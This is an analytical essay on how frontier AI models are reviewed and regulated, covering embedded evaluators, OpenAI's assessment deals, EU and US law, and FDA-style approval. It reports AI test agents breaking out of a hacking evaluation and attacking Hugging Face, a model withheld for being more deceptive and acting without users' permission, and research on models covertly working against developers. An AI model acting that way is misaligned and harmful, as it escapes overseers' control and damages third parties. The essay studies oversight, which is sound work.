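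Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them. But that doesn't justify hiding the threshold for review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules for encryption have long set public limits, such as key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* takes a more relaxed view, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe and that the review is mainly useful for giving the government an early look at upcoming models. If so, the public shouldn't treat a developer's participation as evidence that its model is safe.

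The order added this classified review to older testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI works through voluntary agreements with individual developers and can't hold back a model either.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Within weeks of the order, the government used a separate export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, for nineteen days. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. In the same period, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before releasing it more widely.

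De Mooy writes that the government had published no criteria or timetable for any of this, and that the companies probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them. The Trump administration had also banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Without published criteria, outsiders can't easily tell whether a suspension is based on evidence about the model or on a dispute with its developer.

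The episode also makes the June order look less voluntary, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nineteen days has a strong reason to accept an invitation from the same government.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), but the institute needs developers' agreement to examine their models and has no power to delay a release. It can publish its own findings, which proved useful with Astra because OpenAI's launch announcement had left out the simulated supply-chain attacks. But AISI's account appeared 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, so it could warn users but came too late to inform the decision to release.

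The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. But the developer doesn't need approval to put the model on the market.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. A developer that signs it agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and to bring in independent outside evaluators, whom the developer finds and chooses itself. It can skip the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified.

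Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can call on the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

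The Commission can choose the tester and compel the developer to cooperate, which AISI and CAISI cannot do. But it would normally act after release, when it has too little information or sees signs of a serious risk. That may be soon enough for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off, but it is too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

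### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. The report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

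New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get permission before release.

Developers write the frameworks themselves, so they set much of the standard that others will hold them to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the Californian law and the European code. Companies often leave themselves discretion in such documents, for example by promising to consider a pause without saying who would decide on it.

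Two Californian bills dealt with the reviewers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get a defence against some lawsuits. If these organisations competed for developers' business, they could face the same pressure as Europe's notified bodies. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also collect reports of auditor misconduct. A register makes it easier to expose a bad auditor, but a developer could still pick the most lenient registered auditor.

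### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

OpenAI has given some outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

Reviewers would still miss some dangers if they had more time with the finished model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A reviewer who tested only the public product might have found almost nothing. OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they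 ran with ChatGPT's set-up, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Apollo's other reasons concern the company as much as the model. A developer may use a model internally long before release, and the danger then depends on whether the developer monitors all of that use and how its staff respond to a warning. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, could check both.

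In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators and let them publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

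### The evaluators' conditions

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they thought the promises should mean. Their open letter, published as the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. It says evaluators should control their reports, except for time-limited redactions to protect a few interests such as security and trade secrets. It also says they should be able to go directly to the company's board and be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering.

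The letter's independence rules would bar AI companies from owning or governing an evaluator, having other significant business with it, or making its payment depend on its findings. These rules would exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they would still let the company choose its evaluator. An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is fixed. The auditors in Gujarat were lenient when the plants they audited chose them.

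Evaluators who take no fee can feel this pressure too. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models "incentivize" a cordial relationship with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on safety in the nuclear industry, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met the people they assess. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

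### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also had a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. This seems to conflict with the open letter's condition on other significant business. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest.

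Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's evaluation fees, so it could be harder to intimidate than a small non-profit. But it could lose much more than those fees if a critical report damages its partnership with Anthropic.

METR's position at Anthropic is closer to what the letter asked for. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and had begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

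The new arrangement is much broader than METR's earlier review of Claude Opus 5.5, which examined only whether the model could speed up AI research, not whether it behaved as intended. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the earlier work, but METR approved the final text.

### Who controls publication

The promise of editorial independence soon conflicted with the companies' fear that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

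Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

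The companies still differ after these replies. Anthropic could use a right of approval to block a new evaluator's conclusion, while OpenAI can use a right to redact to remove the evidence behind one. Redaction is the smaller power if readers can see that something was removed. It can still do a lot of damage, because details of how a company trains a model may be both its most valuable secrets and the best evidence of why the model misbehaves.

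The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can influence a report without having a veto over it. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

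OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Because developers are free to refuse evaluators access, a clause about editorial control cannot remove that concern.

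### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI chose all four, and it can redact confidential information before they publish:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and staff | Two reports |
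| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | Its findings |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
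| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs and unwanted behaviour | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's staff |

The assessors will see much that outsiders normally don't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the materials OpenAI will share when an assessment needs them. Apollo will test claims specific enough to disprove, such as that no model has tried to subvert its developers' controls during internal use. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI around the same time, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", so Apollo can compare its findings with that figure.

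Still, this is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour but got one training run. A second assessment depends on further agreement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages.

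OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027 that gives broader access.

The evaluators' financial arrangements with OpenAI vary. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing and provides equipment and workspace. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's work looks more like a contractor's. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

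The agreements' best feature may be that they let assessors disclose the limits of their assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Apollo can explain publicly which questions it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These disclosures should at least help readers tell which conclusions have weak support.

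No assessor can stop a release, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. But Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The committee can halt a release, and it will have evidence that doesn't come only from OpenAI's managers. It is unclear whether the committee would act on that evidence, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, saw early warning signs that the non-profit was not exercising enough oversight.

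### Talking to employees

The dispute over access to staff intensified because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the company's technical contact for the outside investigators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration.

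The researchers later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access during the week he left. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

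A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who shares secrets without permission, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether these three did. Even if the dismissals were fair, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything that OpenAI has not cleared.

The agreements do little to reassure employees. OpenAI approves in advance which of them Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. The rule on publication protects OpenAI from rumours, but Erika Cheung could hardly have exposed Theranos's faulty blood tests if she had first had to go through the company.

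### Two bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on reviewing frontier models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on July 23, 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports, published information about each model and ongoing assessments of catastrophic risk. The duties would depend on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists a Democrat, Lori Trahan, among the bill's original co-sponsors.

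Anthropic has proposed its own draft bill, which Politico described in October and Reuters summarised. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. Developers would have to be open about their test results, and could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. Neither Reuters nor Ripon Advance describes how reviewers would be assigned to developers. Both bills would make outside review compulsory, but if developers choose their reviewers, the reviewers would have an interest in being hired again.

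The bills differ most on who could stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other department could suspend one. The government would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

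A secretary can act faster than a court but is more exposed to political pressure. A judge would have to see evidence, which would probably make it harder to impose another suspension like June's without explanation. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The draft's deadline for warnings also has a gap, because the 72 hours for reporting an imminent danger would start only when evaluators complete their assessment. An evaluator who found such a danger in the first week of a four-month assessment would not yet be under that deadline.

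The Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's lawyers expect them to press for rules on frontier models, though divided government makes any law uncertain. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would create a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the public agency that houses CAISI, instead of by an evaluator the developer picked.

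## Whether drug-style approval suits advanced AI

At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Sam Altman proposed a government agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI models. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises AI companies, called for something like the FDA at the same hearing. American developers still don't need a licence. Whether licensing would help depends on how closely an AI model resembles a drug, and on whether the worst accidents happen before or after release.

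### Tests backed by a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's method "approval regulation". The regulator requires a company to run experiments before taking a further step, usually selling the product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Many rules include only one of these two parts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, required developers to report certain test results but gave the government no power to reject a model.

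Because the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, it can also tell the company how to test it. The agency demands stronger evidence than companies would need to satisfy themselves, so they test more than they otherwise would. Companies also earn more from new drugs than from old ones, which gives them a strong reason to keep the trust of the agency that will judge their next one.

Carpenter and Ezell think approval works for drugs because of conditions that took decades to develop. A drug is a particular molecule with a known sponsor. Reviewers know from experience where to look for harm, such as the liver, and trials are usually large enough to estimate how often it occurs. Secret testing or selling is difficult, partly because insurers want a recognised product from a recognised provider.

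AI meets these conditions poorly. A developer can train a model further, or a customer can connect it to new tools, and either change may give it new abilities. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product and whether the old test results still apply. Less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

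The harm is also harder to quantify. A reviewer may be able to imagine an AI system helping to start an epidemic but have no basis for estimating the probability, and the worst danger may be one nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the financial stress tests run before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a big enough fall in house prices.

AI risks can also spread more easily than drug risks. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and a drug that fails its trials isn't sold. But thieves could copy an AI model that its developer decided not to release, and a model could be used to attack people in a country that never approved it. A national AI licence would therefore protect a country's people less than a drug licence does.

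Carpenter and Ezell allow that approval could become workable if frontier models stay so expensive that only a few companies can build them, if regulators can detect unreported training from the computing power it uses, and if testers develop standard measures of the main risks. Countries would also need similar minimum rules. European drug regulation was once laxer but moved towards the American standard, so countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. The FDA's powers grew in steps, starting with a 1906 law that let federal officials act only against medicines already on sale. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning gradually is a poor plan if people can't recover from the first serious accident.

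### The case for a licence

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan based on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer would need the regulator's permission before using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. It would have to submit a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities would grow, and its safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment for each one to show that the model met it. The developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for the model's use.

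The plan has practical advantages because developers all build models in roughly the same order, few can afford to build the largest ones, and a company that needs permission has to share what it knows. *Certified Safe* also cites the safety record of US airlines, which it puts at only two deaths since 2010. That record makes certification look more effective than it is, because it leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the 737 MAX, an aircraft the FAA had approved.

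AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, argues that a regulator is most powerful just before a product goes on sale, when the company wants approval that only the regulator can give. A rich technology company can budget for a fine much more easily than for a ban on selling its product. The FDA's record shows that this power fades quickly after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

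Drug approval also forces companies to find out how well their products work. AI policy has concentrated on risks, but a regulator can't weigh a risk against a benefit that nobody has measured. Developers of general-purpose models rarely make claims precise enough to test. AI Now therefore thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than the models they are built on.

### Capture and political use

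The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that an approval agency would probably fall under the influence of the companies it regulated, and that politicians would use it to punish companies they disliked. AI Now also worries about company influence, although it wants more regulation. It notes that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies whose fees pay for its reviews. The FDA's close work with Biogen on aducanumab showed that companies can influence a regulator without bribing it.

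Cato also considers FDA-style review too heavy for a fast-moving technology. Delay would deprive the public of any good the model could have done in the meantime, including finding security flaws before criminals do. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two opponents of licensing whom AI Now quotes, call it a recipe for "technological stagnation".

Yet Cato thinks the informal American process is even worse than formal licensing. When the government suspended Claude Fable 5, it published no expert evaluation, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the export controls lifted. Congress could pass a statute requiring the government to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Cato therefore wants Congress to create a legal process limited to significant risks.

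This is a good argument for a statute, though it rests largely on one episode. A statute does not guarantee openness, since the FDA kept its rejection letters confidential for decades. But a drug company that received a rejection letter at least knew what the agency had found wrong and could respond.

### An attack before any release decision

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the testing involved an unreleased model. METR's investigators later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A regulator that reviewed models only when developers applied to release them would have had nothing to review before the attack.

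An approval system might have required the test that went wrong. A regulator following *Certified Safe*'s plan would surely want an experiment on hacking, and the developer would run it before asking to release the model. In drug law, permission to begin a trial is therefore a closer comparison than permission to sell. AI developers needed no permission to begin such experiments in July 2026, just as drug companies needed none to begin trials when thalidomide reached American patients.

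As Apollo Research argued, examining the finished product would not have helped. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

A deadline for release can also make testing more dangerous. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages. A company hurrying to submit its results to a regulator might make the same choice.

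The attack also bears on several premises of the 2024 papers. Carpenter and Ezell were right that developing a model can be dangerous in itself, though they worried mainly about others stealing or copying it. *Certified Safe* warned about internal use without the regulator's permission. Banning such use would not have covered an official evaluation, but the paper's proposed review before training would have come before the attack. The attack counts most against AI Now's preference for reviewing applications, because no application was involved.

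*Certified Safe* also assumed that competition leads companies to skimp on safety, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's executives set aside the warnings they received, which supports the assumption. But OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and acted without users' permission. Anthropic delayed early training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI's restraint came after an embarrassing public attack, so it doesn't show what a company would do without one.

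### Permission to train

OpenAI already had a rule for dangerous models in development, but it did not apply in July. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" ability in a field such as hacking needed adequate safeguards before release. Only a model at the next level, "Critical", also needed them during development. OpenAI first rated a model "Critical" on September 1, 2026, and that model, Astra, had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI's separate framework for complying with Californian and European law also concentrates on released models and covers internal use only in some cases.

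OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes that developers be required to explain in a structured document why any frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use safety cases when deciding whether to develop a system, as well as whether to release it.

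A safety case is harder to make for training a model than for flying an aircraft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about deploying a system. But before training, the model does not exist, so nobody can show how it will behave. The argument has to rest largely on whether the model could escape and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI's guidelines therefore cover containment, monitoring and ways to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI's unpredictability makes them hard to write rigorously.

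OpenAI's training guidelines do include some serious checks, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The dissenting report partly addresses Nancy Leveson's complaint, after the Nimrod crash, that people who write safety cases look for favourable evidence and overlook the rest.

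But the author, the dissenter and the senior leaders all work for the sponsor. Suppose each of three leaders has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. The chance that all three miss it is under 3% if they judge independently, but could be close to 30% if they read the same file and face the same pressure to finish the run.

A dissenting report also needs an author who feels safe writing it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers soon after publishing the guidelines. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

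The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By November, OpenAI had described a wider system. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. These checkpoints come at about the right times, but the company still decides whether its own model passes. Under *Certified Safe*'s plan, a regulator would decide on training and release.

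Earlier checks cost money, since OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company that takes on this expense while its competitors don't will fall behind. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have therefore proposed shared limits on capability. Each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed a limit.

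The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This is a surrogate endpoint with some of the usual weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

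### Astra's limited release

OpenAI released a general version of Astra in September 2026 but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI planned to extend these abilities later to people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, giving defenders a head start. During OpenAI's own tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown security flaws, which the company then began reporting to the software's maintainers.

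Early drug trials limit how many people take the drug, whereas OpenAI mainly limited what most people could do with the model. The public's protection therefore depends on how well the safeguards work. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance may be much lower, because similar attempts tend to fail together and OpenAI has other defences, including automatic filters and monitoring of suspicious accounts.

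Each stage also needs to end with a test, as the Rennes drug trial showed. OpenAI did not say in its announcement what the first testers had to find, or not find, before more people got access.

### Drugs and AI compared

| | Drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the product | The molecule stays the same after approval | Developers update models and customers add tools |
| Known endpoints | Death, illness and familiar side effects | Tests of ability, with few agreed measures of the harm to expect |
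| Reversibility | The company can withdraw the drug but not undo injuries | The developer can switch off a model it hosts but not recall downloaded copies |
| Time available | Years of trials, then usually 6 to 10 months of review | Often only days or weeks for outside testers |
| Number of sponsors | Many companies | A handful at the frontier, plus many businesses that adapt their models |

A regulator could deal with a product that keeps changing by licensing a company's methods for training and containing its models, much as the FDA's draft guidance on gene editing would let the agency approve a method for making related therapies. The AI regulator would still need a rule for reopening the review when a model's abilities rose by more than an agreed amount.

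Repeating an AI test costs far less than repeating a drug trial. If a model does no harm in 10,000 independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that it would do harm in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar tasks. But at a million tasks a day, that rate could still mean 300 incidents a day, and the estimate doesn't cover situations the testers did not think of. One patient's reaction to a drug also rarely changes another's, whereas AI agents can act together, as they did against Hugging Face, and testing them one at a time would miss that danger.

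Switching off a hosted model is much faster than recalling a drug, but someone has to notice the problem first. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, its agents probably attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, but the company did not discover this until July 20. Its new monitoring system is supposed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem.

The time a review takes is a less fundamental obstacle than it seems. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after Astra, and a ten-month review would have been far too slow for that schedule. But developers move this fast partly because they are competing, and they could wait longer if their competitors had to wait too. Foreign developers outside the approval system would still put pressure on it, particularly if people could download their models.

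Advanced AI has only a few sponsors, so a regulator could supervise them closely with far fewer people than the more than 60,000 bank examiners American agencies employed in 2022. But it would also have fewer past decisions to learn from than the FDA. Refusing one drug among hundreds rarely threatens the industry, but a company whose leading AI model was refused could lose much of its business, and the regulator could face intense political pressure to reverse the decision.
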